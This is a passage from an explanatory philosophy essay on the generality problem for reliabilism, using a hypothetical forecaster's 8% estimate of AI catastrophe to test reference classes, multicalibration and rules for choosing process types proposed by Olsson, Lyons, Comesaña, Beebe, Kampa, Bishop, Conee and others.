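He has little confidence in the last two classes. AI systems have caused too few recorded deaths to extrapolate to 8 billion, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data. The highest figure for product defects is the share of car models with any recall within fifty years of production, and the lowest is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat.

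To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the more capable species, then to the known threats, and far less to the rest. He also reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated others. He then calculated both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which large values dominate, and the geometric mean of the odds, where tiny values have much more influence. Because the geometric mean multiplies the odds and takes a root, he had to replace zeros with the next smallest value. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.1%.

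The arithmetic mean across all the classes was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.03%, so the choice of averaging method alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 100. His overall estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The text doesn't show how he arrived at the upper end.

This range leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Rao's definition of catastrophe includes. Freitas-Groff separately estimated that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources, based partly on the share that governments and corporations control, his sixth reference class. He suggests that the risk of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the two ranges. But most of the figures in the second range are shares of resources, and a government that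 spends a third of a country's income does not have a one in three chance of taking over.

Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that favours its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which ones an extreme estimate depends on. Only the megafauna gave a probability of extinction near or above one half. His results therefore count somewhat against the view that extinction is more likely than not, but they are compatible with 0.1%, Rao's 8% and 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of reference classes for AI extinction, because they think no suitable class exists.

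Freitas-Groff justifies using reference classes with a claim about a type of reasoning process. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, who argued that estimates based on past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the present one, and he notes that the best forecasters in Tetlock's research typically start from a base rate. Those forecasters often had close precedents to count, so an assessor would have to decide whether starting from the fate of the megafauna is the same type of reasoning.

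### Accuracy within many groups at once

People who make thousands of predictions may not need to choose a single reference class. Roth and Tolbert distinguish finding one individual's probability from finding a *model*, a rule that gives a probability for each person in a population. They argue that large amounts of data can largely solve the second problem but not the first.

A model is consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group is close to the share of members for whom the event happened. A model can be consistent with many overlapping groups at once, a property that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues named *multicalibration* in 2018. The groups can include "everyone to whom the model gave 20%", so ordinary calibration is a special case.

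Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. It has records of 400 patients, 100 in each row of the table below. Model A starts by assigning every patient the overall readmission rate of 30%.

| Patients | Actually readmitted | A at the start | A after checking age | A after checking households | A after comparison with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, living alone | 60% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
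| Over 70, living with others | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 70 or under, living alone | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 70 or under, living with others | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The hospital first checks the age groups. Of the patients over 70, 40% returned, so it raises their predictions by ten percentage points and lowers the younger patients' predictions by the same amount. It then checks households. Of the patients living alone, 40% returned, but their average prediction is 30%, so it adds ten points to their predictions and subtracts ten from the others'. Model A is now consistent with both age groups and both kinds of household.

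Each correction improves the Brier score. If a group's average prediction is wrong by *d*, shifting every prediction in the group by *d* lowers its average Brier score by *d*². Here *d* is 0.1, so the score falls by 0.01 each time. The score can't fall below zero, so the number of sizeable corrections is limited.

After the household check, A is consistent with these four groups but still wrong by ten points for every patient. Suppose the hospital also has a model B, which predicts 60% for older patients living alone and 20% for everyone else. B is consistent with the same four groups, so the checks so far give no reason to prefer either model.

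Roth and Tolbert resolve the disagreement by grouping patients according to which model's prediction is higher. B's predictions are higher than A's for older patients living alone and for younger patients living with others. Over these 200 patients, A predicts 30% on average and B predicts 40%, so they can't both match the outcomes. 40% returned, so the hospital raises A's predictions for this group by ten points. For the remaining patients, A predicts 30%, B predicts 20%, and 20% returned, so the hospital lowers A's predictions by ten points, and the models now agree.

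With four combinations of features, the hospital could have looked up each row. The method is more useful when patients differ in hundreds of ways and no patient has most of the possible combinations. Roth and Tolbert show that the amount of data it needs depends on how closely the models must agree, not on how much the hospital records about each patient. If both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less, roughly 34,000 cases are enough to make them agree to within five percentage points for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence.

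Even so, the hospital would not know the probability for a particular patient, who might be among the 5% on whom the models still disagree. Nor would it know the probability just because the models agreed. Suppose half of the 100 older patients living alone have heart failure, and 90% of these were readmitted, compared with 30% of the rest. Both models give all 100 patients a 60% probability of readmission. The hospital could add heart failure to its list of groups, but patients will always differ in other ways, and eventually the groups become too small for their frequencies to be informative.

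An assessor could apply the same idea to process types by asking whether Rao is calibrated on geopolitics, on AI and on rare events, without deciding which of these is the relevant type. The philosopher Jeffrey Tolly has similarly proposed that a process should be reliable under several types. Such a test would be harder to pass by luck or by doing well on easy questions. But it would not cover rare events involving AI, where Rao has no record, and any single forecast would barely affect the result. If Rao had said 1% instead of 8%, the average of the 76 AI forecasts would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

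## Proposed rules for choosing the process type

An assessor can check Rao's record within many groups, but most reliabilists want a rule that picks one relevant type for each piece of reasoning. Conee and Feldman require the rule to be general, give plausible verdicts and avoid relying on another standard of good reasoning. Philosophers have tried to base such a rule on everyday speech, cognitive psychology, the believer's evidence and statistics.

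Much of their discussion concerns quick perceptual beliefs, such as Smith's belief that there is a maple tree near the house. Rao's forecast is harder to classify. We can suppose that Rao took three months to reach it, and it concerns whether an event will happen by 2100.

### Everyday description

The simplest rule is to choose the type that most closely matches how people ordinarily classify ways of forming beliefs. If someone asked how Smith came to believe that there was a maple nearby, most people would answer that she saw it, without mentioning the day of the week or her shoes. Conee and Feldman objected that several ordinary descriptions fit her glance, including "perceiving", "seeing" and "seeing in good light", and that these differ in reliability.

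Defenders of the rule reply that people may still agree on one description in practice. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to name the things in pictures. People overwhelmingly called a Labrador a "dog" rather than a "Labrador" or an "animal". Psychologists call this middle level of generality the *basic level*. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) argued that only experiments could settle whether people agree in the same way about belief-forming processes.

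Olsson described a suitable test in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016). One group of people watches film clips and judges whether the character in each clip has a justified belief. A separate group watches the same clips and judges whether the character formed the belief reliably. He takes Conee and Feldman to predict that the first group would mostly agree, while the second group's answers would be scattered because its members would have different process types in mind.

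Jönsson (2013), in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence*, reported three experiments. In the first two, participants named the processes behind people's beliefs. According to Beddor, participants watched clips from the crime dramas *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and had to say, for example, how a character called Dominic came to believe that there was a bomb in a school. For 12 of the 16 prompts, over half the participants chose the same verb. The third experiment compared judgements of reliability with judgements of justification and knowledge. Some participants rated how reliable each character's process was, others rated how justified the belief was, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated.

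These results count against the prediction of scattered answers, but they don't show that the shared verb names the relevant type. Viewers may have formed a general impression of how well each detective reasoned and used it to answer whichever question they got. An evidentialist would expect the same correlation. Lyons adds in *Algorithm and Parameters* that a theory of what drives people's judgements about justification is different from a theory of which beliefs are justified.

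Everyday verbs also leave out things that affect justification. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. A museum employee then tells her that it is white and that the artist has hidden red lights around it. If Dina ignores this and continues to believe that the sculpture is red, her belief is no longer justified, but most people would still say that she believes it is red because she saw it.

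People who watched a film of Rao at work would probably say that Rao "forecast" or "estimated" the risk. That type would include all 400 of Rao's scored forecasts, so it would be too broad to separate careful work from guesses. Viewers might disagree about narrower verbs. "Calculated" describes the multiplication well, but a viewer who thought the four probabilities had little support could fairly say "guessed".

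Olsson also has a more exact rule, which Lyons quotes. It finds the narrowest category in a given system that fits the token. The relevant type is the broadest fitting category that gets the same verdict, reliable or unreliable, as the narrowest. Suppose a type is reliable if its average Brier score is below 0.25. If the narrowest category is "Rao's forecasts about AI", its score is 0.28, so the 8% forecast counts as unreliable. If the narrowest category is "Rao's forecasts about rare events", its score is 0.04, so the forecast counts as reliable, and the relevant type is all Rao's forecasts, which are also reliable. In both cases the narrowest category determines the verdict. Lyons objects that, unless something limits how narrow this category can be, it will contain only the belief in question, which will then be justified if and only if it is true.

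### Psychological algorithm

Alston used psychology to identify the relevant type. A person belongs to countless classes, such as things that weigh more than ten pounds, but being human is more fundamental than most of them. Alston thought that every belief-forming process similarly has one type that is something like its natural kind. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, summarise his rule as choosing the most specific natural kind that is psychologically realistic. Conee and Feldman replied that several sciences can classify a single glance, since it is an electrochemical and organic process as well as a visual one.

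Lyons has worked out the psychological approach in more detail. He defines the relevant type as the complete algorithm for every psychological process that causally contributed to the belief, together with the values of the parameters that affected those processes.

An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. To multiply 12 by 34, someone could look up the answer in a large table, add 34 twelves, or work digit by digit as children learn at school. All three give 408, but they are different algorithms. A parameter is a general variable, such as lighting, attention or mood, that systematically affects how a mind runs an algorithm. Lyons includes parameters because people may use the same algorithm to see in dim light as in daylight, but what they see in dim light deserves less trust.

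Without some limit, both parts of the rule would produce types with only one member. Someone could argue that recognising dogs and recognising cats are different algorithms because they have different inputs and outputs. Lyons asks whether part of the underlying mechanism could do one job without the other. If no brain injury could destroy the ability to recognise dogs while sparing the ability to recognise cats, the same algorithm does both. He also counts a variable as a parameter only if it appears in psychological laws. There are presumably no laws about how people see cows in Cambridge on Tuesdays, so neither the city nor the day affects the type.

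The main attraction of this rule is that assessors can't pick a type to suit a verdict they have already reached, because facts about the mind determine the type, even if nobody knows them yet. The rule also handles more complicated cases than Smith's. Lyons describes an uncle who picks up a political belief from a television channel. His process combines hearing, understanding speech and accepting what others say, rather than being simply "watching television". Its parameters might include how well the claim fits his other beliefs and how much he likes the channel.

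Rao's three months of work are harder to fit into the scheme. By Lyons's test they involved many algorithms, because an injury could destroy Rao's ability to multiply without affecting Rao's memory of past pandemics. We could call the whole period one algorithm only in the loose sense that any series of steps is a procedure. A complete description would have to cover thousands of episodes of reading, remembering, comparing, listening and calculating, along with Rao's mood and attention during each. Nobody, including Rao, is likely to go through the same series again.

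A reliabilist could ask how accurate the same series *would* be on other questions. But another question would have led Rao to different documents and conversations, so it would not have produced the same series. Psychologists would also need to know how people turn a vague sense that a problem might go unnoticed into a figure such as 0.25.

Lyons also deliberately leaves open how far back a process goes and in which environment we should measure its reliability. These questions make little difference to Smith's glance, but for Rao the answers determine whether the early research counts as part of the process and whether success over the past few years is any evidence about the rest of the century.

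An assessor could still apply the rule to parts of the forecast. The multiplication would pass easily. Rao may also use the process that produced the 0.25 to judge whether governments will notice a crisis in time. If the algorithm and parameters are the same, the two judgements belong to the same type despite their different subject matter, and Rao's geopolitical forecasts become evidence about the 0.25. But someone would first have to show that Rao makes both judgements in the same way.

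### Content and evidence

Under a rule Juan Comesaña published in 2006, if someone believes a proposition *p* on the basis of evidence *e*, the relevant type is "believing *p* on the basis of *e*". This rule doesn't depend on how the mind works. Smith's type would be believing that there is a maple tree nearby on the basis of her visual experience. It leaves out her shoes and the day because her belief isn't based on them. The rule also assigns different types to a Poirot who relies on the clues and one who relies on a ouija board.

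Lyons objects that the rule leaves out how a person gets from the evidence to the belief. Suppose Rao and a colleague both base a forecast of 8% on the same documents. Rao works through the conditional steps, while the colleague reads everything and settles on a figure that feels right. Their forecasts have the same content and evidence, so they belong to the same type and get the same grade.

A more serious difficulty for one-off events is that every forecast in the type is about the same event. When many people look at different trees and believe that there is a maple nearby, some will be right and others wrong, whereas the proposition that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is either true for everyone or false for everyone. If a thousand forecasters studied Rao's evidence and all said 8%, they would all get the same score, so the type's average score would be the same as the score for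 Rao's forecast alone.

Forecasts of 8% for a thousand *separate* events would be much more informative, but Comesaña's rule excludes this test because each forecast would have different content.

Comesaña could count other possible worlds so that the outcome doesn't determine the forecast's grade. But an assessor would then have to know the disputed probability before grading the forecast, as with Pettigrew's narrow processes.

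Considering possible worlds didn't solve the problem with Nelson's mathematical truth, and the philosopher J. D. Matheson has pointed out that laws of nature raise the same problem. The force of gravity falls with the square of the distance in all nearby worlds, so the type "believing this on the basis of a horoscope" counts as perfectly reliable.

In 2019 Jeffrey Tolly, writing about knowledge, proposed a change that would deal with the horoscope case. He kept Comesaña's way of describing types but argued that each token has several relevant types. The process must be reliable under the exact description of its content and evidence, and also under broader descriptions that cover similar contents and evidence. One broader description is believing claims about physics on the basis of horoscopes. That process is unreliable, so the believer doesn't know the law of gravity.

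Colour vision shows why the broader types matter. A woman might always recognise one shade of red but misjudge every other shade. When she sees that red, her exact type is reliable, but the broader type, "judging an object's shade by how it looks", is not, and it seems wrong to say that she knows the shade. On Tolly's account, whether someone knows also depends on the surroundings. A man who misjudges only violet things can know that an object is orange in an ordinary place, but perhaps not on a planet where 80% of objects are violet.

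If we extend Tolly's idea to credences, Rao's forecast belongs to a series of increasingly broad types:

| Type | Scored forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Giving 8% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 on Rao's evidence | 0 | None |
| Giving low probabilities to other AI disasters on similar evidence | 0 | None |
| Giving probabilities to questions about AI | 75 | 0.28 |
| Giving probabilities to questions of any kind | 400 | 0.17 |

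Tolly doesn't say how different a type can be from the original and still count. If the AI forecasts are similar enough, and the pass mark is again 0.25, Rao's forecast fails Tolly's standard. Even an excellent score on those 75 questions wouldn't be enough for it to pass, because nobody has tested the two narrowest types.

### Statistical relevance

James Beebe's 2004 rule uses statistics to decide how narrow a type should be. It has two stages, which Dutant and Olsson set out in detail. A type is eligible only if all its members solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, using the same kind of cognitive system. The relevant type is then the broadest eligible type that contains the token and is *homogeneous*, meaning that no further factor changes the probability of a true belief. A factor *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

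P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*)

Suppose people have used one visual procedure to identify 100 trees, and the shares in the table reflect the real probabilities.

| Group | Beliefs | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Good light | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Poor light | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Good light, on a Wednesday | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Good light, on another day | 40 | 36 | 90% |

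Light changes the probability of being right, so the full group isn't homogeneous and we have to divide it. The day makes no difference within the good-light group, so we stop there, and the reliability of Smith's process is 90%. The rule seems to avoid both of Feldman's problems, because it separates beliefs of different quality without dividing them more than necessary. It also excludes Wednesdays by calculation instead of intuition. Goldman thought it was one of four candidate solutions that deserved special attention, though he wondered whether it would always produce an answer.

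### How reliability collapses into truth

We could also divide the 50 beliefs formed in good light into the 45 that were true and the five that were false. Dutant and Olsson show that this ruins the rule. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a token produced a true belief and Beebe's rule selects type *T* for it. *T* must then be homogeneous.
2. Let *T*+ contain all the members of *T* that produced true beliefs. Its success rate is 100%.
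3. *T*+ is an eligible type. Its members all belong to *T*, so they solve the same problem by the same procedure on the same kind of system.
4. If the success rate of *T* were below 100%, "produced a true belief" would be a statistically relevant factor, and *T* would not be homogeneous.
5. So the success rate of *T* is 100%.

The same reasoning gives a rate of 0% whenever the belief is false. The rule therefore either selects no type or makes every true belief perfectly justified, including lucky guesses.

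Dutant and Olsson argue that ignoring small differences in reliability would not help, because any group containing both true and false beliefs can be divided in a way that makes a large difference. If 80% of the beliefs in a group are true, selecting only the true ones raises the rate by 20 points, and selecting only the false ones lowers it by 80. Whatever the starting rate, one of the two changes is at least 50 points.

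The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on the probability of single events inspired Beebe's rule, had ruled out such divisions, but Beebe left this restriction out. If we want to know how often people draw a red ball from an urn, Salmon would let us consider every third draw, but not "every draw of a red ball", because we can't identify those draws without looking at the result.

Dutant and Olsson argue that restoring it would not be enough. They imagine that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple, a terrible method that usually works near maples. "Near maple trees" is therefore a statistically relevant factor, and so is "near traces of maple DNA", which does not mention whether her belief is true. The rule would include these factors in the type and count her belief as reliably formed. In general, it would measure how likely she was to be right in the circumstances, whether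 or not her method contributed.

Rao's forecast could suffer from the opposite kind of luck. Suppose an AI company has already made a disastrous design choice that nobody has noticed. This raises the probability of a catastrophe, so an assessor following the rule would have to include it in the type. Rao's 8% might then look far too low, even though nobody could have expected Rao to know about the mistake.

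Dutant and Olsson also show that two overlapping types can both be the broadest homogeneous type for the same token. This objection seems less damaging, because the assessor would get the same grade from either type. If both types are homogeneous, their overlap must have the same success rate as each of them, so the two types must have the same rate.

The original rule gives strange results when applied to probabilities. Suppose an assessor groups all forecasts of 8% and asks how often the events happened. Whether the event happened is a relevant factor, so the assessor must narrow the group that includes Rao's forecast until it contains only events that happened or only events that didn't. The 8% will then be 92 points too low if there is a catastrophe and eight points too high if there isn't. Only forecasts of 0% or 100% could match their groups exactly.

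Even if we exclude divisions by outcome, an assessor would find it hard to know when to stop dividing. Beebe meant real differences in probability, but an assessor has only a record. Suppose Rao's individual scores on AI questions have a standard deviation of 0.3. If we split the 75 questions in half at random, the average scores of the two halves would differ by 0.07 or more about a third of the time. A difference of that size between Rao's morning and afternoon forecasts could therefore be due to chance.

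### Kampa's repair

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa tries to save Beebe's rule by restricting how we can divide a type. A narrower type is admissible only if its members solve a narrower kind of problem, use a narrower procedure or run on a narrower kind of cognitive system. The relevant type is the broadest one that is both admissible and homogeneous.

In Kampa's example, a type has five members, three of which produced true beliefs and two false ones. Beebe's rule would require us to separate the true beliefs from the false, but Kampa's doesn't allow this, because whether a belief turned out true isn't a difference in the problem, the procedure or the system. The original type, with a reliability of 60%, remains the relevant one for all five beliefs. For the same reason, we can't divide the type by date or time.

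This restriction seems to exclude too much. Smith sees a duck on a sunny day, and Jones sees one in fog. Smith's belief is better justified, but the weather is not part of either person's mind. Kampa replies that the weather affects the visual information a person receives, and that this input partly defines the problem the person is solving. Smith and Jones have different inputs, so their processes can belong to different types.

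But dividing types by their inputs may bring back the original collapse. Suppose each of the five beliefs in Kampa's example came from a slightly different input. The inputs that led to the three true beliefs form a narrower set, so they define a narrower problem. The type containing only those three beliefs is then admissible and has a success rate of 100%.

Kampa can partly avoid this by describing inputs through the concepts a person applies to them. Two people who both see a shade simply as purple would share an input, even if the shade was mauve, and the same input could lead to truth on one occasion and error on another. This may work for ducks and colours, but Rao's inputs include three months of documents and conversations, and under almost any informative description nobody else has had the same ones. Kampa suggests that reliabilists can count possible members of a type if it has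 only one actual member, but in Rao's case assessing those possible members depends on the disputed probability.

The assessor also has to decide which problem Rao was solving. Dutant and Olsson note that even Smith could be identifying the species of a tree, identifying the species of that particular tree, or finding out whether there are any maples nearby. Rao could be estimating a probability, the probability of a rare event, or the risk from AI. Rao's scores differ greatly across the parts of the record that correspond to these problems. Kampa's rule allows all three divisions, and Rao has no record on the narrowest problem that fits the forecast, which is estimating the risk of a rare event caused by AI.

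### Four verdicts on Rao

Each rule gives a different type for Rao's 8%. Only everyday description reliably leads to a score an assessor could calculate today, because it leaves out nearly everything about how Rao reached the figure.

| Rule | Type for Rao's forecast | Verdict on the 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday description | "Making a forecast" | Passes, with an average score of 0.17, as would any other forecast by Rao |
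| Psychological algorithm | Three months of mental processes, with all their parameters | Unknown, because nobody can describe the type or test it |
| Content and evidence | Giving 8% to this proposition on this evidence | Depends on the outcome or, if other possible worlds count, on the disputed probability; on Tolly's version, fails if Rao's AI forecasts are similar enough |
| Statistical relevance | A group in which the event always happens or never does | Eight points too high or 92 points too low, depending on the outcome; on Kampa's version, depends on how the assessor describes the problem |

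## Whether every theory of good reasoning needs such a rule

None of these rules lets an assessor calculate a verdict on Rao's forecast that also reflects how Rao reasoned. This would be a reason to prefer a rival theory if the rival could do without a rule for choosing types. Some philosophers don't try to find the relevant type, and reply instead that if reliabilists have to provide a rule, so does everyone else. Tolly (2017) defends this kind of reply in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*.

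Some other theories clearly need such a rule too. Many philosophers think that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it, a condition called *safety*. In an example from Baker-Hytch, Lizzie believes it is raining because her trustworthy roommate has just come in from the rain and told her so. Lizzie nearly checked a weather app instead, and a glitch had left the app showing last week's forecast of constant rain. She could therefore easily have believed it was raining when it wasn't, yet she seems to know that it is raining. To count this as knowledge, a defender of safety has to consider only cases in which Lizzie uses the same method. But that method could be described as trusting what people say or as trusting this roommate about weather she has just been out in, and the choice affects how easily Lizzie could have been wrong.

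Evidentialism is a harder case, because evidentialists don't need to measure the reliability of a method.

### What a belief is based on

Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that evidentialists face the generality problem too. To explain what was wrong with Poirot's reliance on a ouija board, they have to say what it takes to base a belief on something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Comesaña thinks any attempt to say this will face the generality problem or one very like it. He adds that if evidentialists take the idea of basing for granted, reliabilists may do the same and use it to choose process types.

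Basing is hard to define. Rao's 8% had many causes, including the history of disasters, the other forecasters' objections and perhaps a deadline that ended the work. The deadline wouldn't be part of the basis, so a basis must be more than a cause. Even a belief that helps cause another belief isn't always a basis for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which someone sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but he didn't base the second belief on the first.

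But evidentialists have less to do than reliabilists. Once they know what Rao's forecast is based on, they can ask whether that evidence supports 8%, without looking at any other forecasts. A reliabilist still has to decide how similar the basis of another forecast must be for it to belong to the same type. Comesaña's answer was that the evidence and the content must both be the same, which leaves Rao's forecast in a type whose members all concern the same event. His argument may entitle reliabilists to talk about basing, but basing alone doesn't give them a usable type.

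Evidentialists can avoid sorting episodes of reasoning into types, but they have a different difficulty with Rao. They have to say which probability the history of disasters supports. That depends on which disasters we count, so they still have to sort events into reference classes.

### Citing a reliable method

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, starts from the fact that people sometimes justify a belief by saying they used a reliable method. In his main example, a doctor called Sandra must judge whether Sam, who has had a heart attack, is at high risk of dying from another within 30 days without special treatment. She uses a simple procedure she knows is more accurate than doctors' own judgement. The procedure classifies patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours. Of the rest, it classifies anyone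 aged 62.5 or under as low risk, and older patients as high risk only if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm.

The procedure puts Sam at low risk, and Sandra believes it. Unless she has other evidence that something is wrong, her belief seems justified. Bishop's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any plausible theory must allow that Sandra's belief is justified by her knowledge that a reliable method produced it.
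2. The process that produced her belief also belongs to countless other types, some of them unreliable.
3. The reliability of her method can therefore justify her belief only if that method is the relevant type.
4. Without a principled rule for choosing types, nobody can explain why it is the relevant type.
5. So every plausible theory needs such a rule.

Bishop uses the example of Paula to show what goes wrong without a rule. She balances her chequebook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying that they came from a very reliable process, the one that produced her beliefs between noon and five o'clock.

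An opponent might say that the relevant type is whatever method the person decided to use. That works for Sandra, but Paula can also decide to use "forming beliefs between noon and five". The opponent might instead say that Sandra has ordinary inductive evidence: most beliefs her method produces are true, and it produced this belief, so this belief is probably true. Bishop replies that Paula can reason in the same way.

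The opponent could also say that Sam's age and blood pressure justify Sandra's belief by themselves, without her knowledge of the method. Bishop answers with the example of someone who knows very little about American history but has overwhelming evidence that a certain expert is nearly always right about it. When the expert says that Lincoln was the sixteenth president, this person is justified in believing it, and only the expert's reliability can explain why the belief is better justified than one based on ordinary hearsay.

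Finally, the opponent might treat it as a basic principle that certain methods justify the beliefs they produce, without explaining this by the methods' reliability. Bishop points out that nobody has stated a principle that would approve Sandra's method and reject Paula's. If someone did, reliabilists could borrow it. He imagines another doctor, Andres, whose mind naturally follows Sandra's procedure without his knowing how it works or how reliable it is. A principle that identified the relevant type for Sandra should also identify it for Andres. Bishop sees no reason to think reliabilism's rivals have an easier task, though he doesn't claim they will never find a principle.

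### A track record as evidence

Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples raise no such problem for some theories, and that evidentialists can explain why the beliefs are justified without anything like a rule for choosing types.

One way to do this is to return to the inductive reply and include everything Paula knows. Suppose she did 3,000 sums, got 99% of them right, and then formed ten optimistic beliefs, all false. Of her 3,010 beliefs, 2,970 (98.7%) were true. But Paula knows that the belief she is defending is one of the last ten and that she didn't reach it by arithmetic. This evidence defeats the inference from the 98.7%. Sandra has no comparable reason to think that her procedure will fail for Sam.

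On this account, Bishop's third premise is false. Evidence that a method is reliable can support a belief even if the method isn't *the* relevant type, because that evidence is only part of what the person has, and the rest can outweigh it. Reliabilists can't say this so easily, since they think the reliability of a process itself makes a belief justified.

A forecaster can do much the same as Paula. Rao's 400 forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.17. Suppose Rao adds 600 forecasts on trivial questions, such as whether a secure government will still be in office tomorrow, and scores 0.001 on each. The average for all 1,000 falls to 0.068. A client who knows about the trivial questions should disregard the improvement, and doesn't need a theory of process types to see why. So far, Conee's argument is the stronger one.

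But the client still has to decide what the original 400 forecasts imply about the 8%. Rao did well on geopolitics and badly on AI progress, and the client doesn't know enough to tell which is the better guide to a forecast of AI catastrophe. An evidentialist can accept that the record gives only weak or mixed support for trusting the 8%. A reliabilist needs a more definite answer, because on that theory Rao's justification depends on how reliable the relevant type is. Conee therefore seems right that evidentialists don't face the same theoretical problem. Bishop's argument is still a good warning to Rao, who can't just cite an average score and has to give the client a reason to think the scored forecasts resemble the new one.

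Tolly is more sympathetic to Bishop. In his dissertation, *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016), he also questions whether reliabilists have to provide a rule. He sets out four ways to argue against reliabilism from the lack of a rule and rejects all of them.

### Geraldine's basketball shots

Goldman's later work suggests one reason why reliabilists might manage without a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of Geraldine, who enjoys shooting baskets. Her success depends on how she focuses on the hoop, how she grips the ball, the angle at which she hits the backboard, and much else. Her friend Henry watches as she sinks more than 80% of her shots and sees that she uses roughly the same technique each time. He couldn't describe the technique in detail, but he can conclude that she uses some fairly reliable type of process.

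Goldman drew two lessons from this. The first was that the generality problem also arises outside theories of justification, since people call all sorts of processes reliable. Jonathan Adler and Michael Levin had made a similar point in 2002 about the processes that scientists cite in explanations, according to an abstract on PhilArchive. The second was that people can correctly call a process reliable, and be justified in doing so, without being able to specify its type in any detail. He therefore doubted that reliabilists must find a unique type for every belief.

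Henry's conclusion is reasonable because he has seen so many shots. If Geraldine had only an even chance of sinking each shot, she would sink 80 or more out of 100 less than one time in a billion. Something about the way she shoots must explain her success.

Even so, Henry has sorted the shots by grouping together those Geraldine takes at this gym with roughly the same technique. He has no grounds for expecting her to sink 80% from the halfway line, though he could find out by asking her to try.

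Someone who studied Rao's 300 geopolitical forecasts could reason as Henry does. If the questions were hard enough, the observer could conclude that Rao has a good method for answering them, even without knowing what the method is. The 8% is a single forecast on a different subject, and nobody will know the outcome until 2100. To apply the geopolitical record to it, the observer has to know whether Rao used the same method and whether it works as well on the new question. That requires some idea of what the method is, which Henry didn't need.

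Goldman may still be right that Rao's reasoning has some degree of reliability that nobody can specify. This would help defend reliabilism as an account of what justification is, but it wouldn't help an assessor who has to grade the forecast.

### The evaluator's purpose

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that demanding a general principle for choosing types is unreasonable, because the context in which someone evaluates a belief determines which type counts. He pointed out that people easily use the word "reliable" in everyday life, even though everything they apply it to belongs to many types. His view is a form of *contextualism*, which holds that the same sentence about knowledge or justification can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

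Conee and Feldman agree that context sometimes picks out a type. In their example, Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. He then jump-starts the car and says the process he just used is reliable. Everyone can tell which type he means because he has just listed the options.

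They object that people rarely list options when they talk about knowledge. If Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may have no particular process in mind, and whether he is thinking of "seeing" or "seeing well-lit trees" doesn't seem to matter to the truth of his remark. He may also be thinking of the wrong process. Suppose he sees Smith catch a brief glimpse of a bird in poor light and denies that she knows its species. In fact, she recognised its song, so the reliability of identifying birds from a brief glimpse has no bearing on whether she knows.

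We can test these objections on two people evaluating Rao. An employer wants someone to forecast geopolitical events over the next year, and an official is deciding whether to pay for precautions against an AI catastrophe based on the 8%. The employer will look at the geopolitical score of 0.15 and call Rao reliable. The official will care more about the score of 0.28 on AI progress and may call Rao unreliable. A contextualist can say that both are right.

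The objection that context doesn't determine the type is weaker here than in Smith's case, because both evaluators know what they want the forecasts for. The objection about the bird still applies. If the official assumes that Rao multiplied conditional steps, but Rao copied the 8% from a friend, the official will be grading reasoning that never took place. Contextualists could avoid this by using the evaluator's purpose to choose only among types that the actual reasoning belongs to.

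But the two evaluators are answering different questions. The employer is judging Rao as a forecaster and may not care about the 8%, while the official is judging that particular forecast. In a 2009 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Christopher Lepock argues that people use reliability at different levels of generality for different kinds of appraisal, some of beliefs and some of believers. This explains well why the employer and the official can both be right. It also means the employer's favourable verdict on Rao doesn't give the official a reason to accept the 8%.

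The official's purpose doesn't settle how to grade the 8% either. Rao has no scored forecasts of rare AI disasters, and two officials with the same purpose could disagree about whether to use the forecasts about geopolitics or those about AI progress. Ernest Sosa has suggested that the relevant types are those the believer's community can usefully generalise about, but Conee and Feldman reply that several types may be useful.

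McKenna (2015), in *Reliabilism and Relativism*, develops a relativist version of Heller's idea. Relativists typically think that a claim's truth can depend on the context of the person assessing it, who need not be the person who made it. On such a view, if the employer said that Rao's forecast is justified, the official could reject that statement as false even if it was true by the employer's standards. This would change whose context matters, but two officials in the same position would still have no way to settle their disagreement.

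### Conclusions with no suitable type

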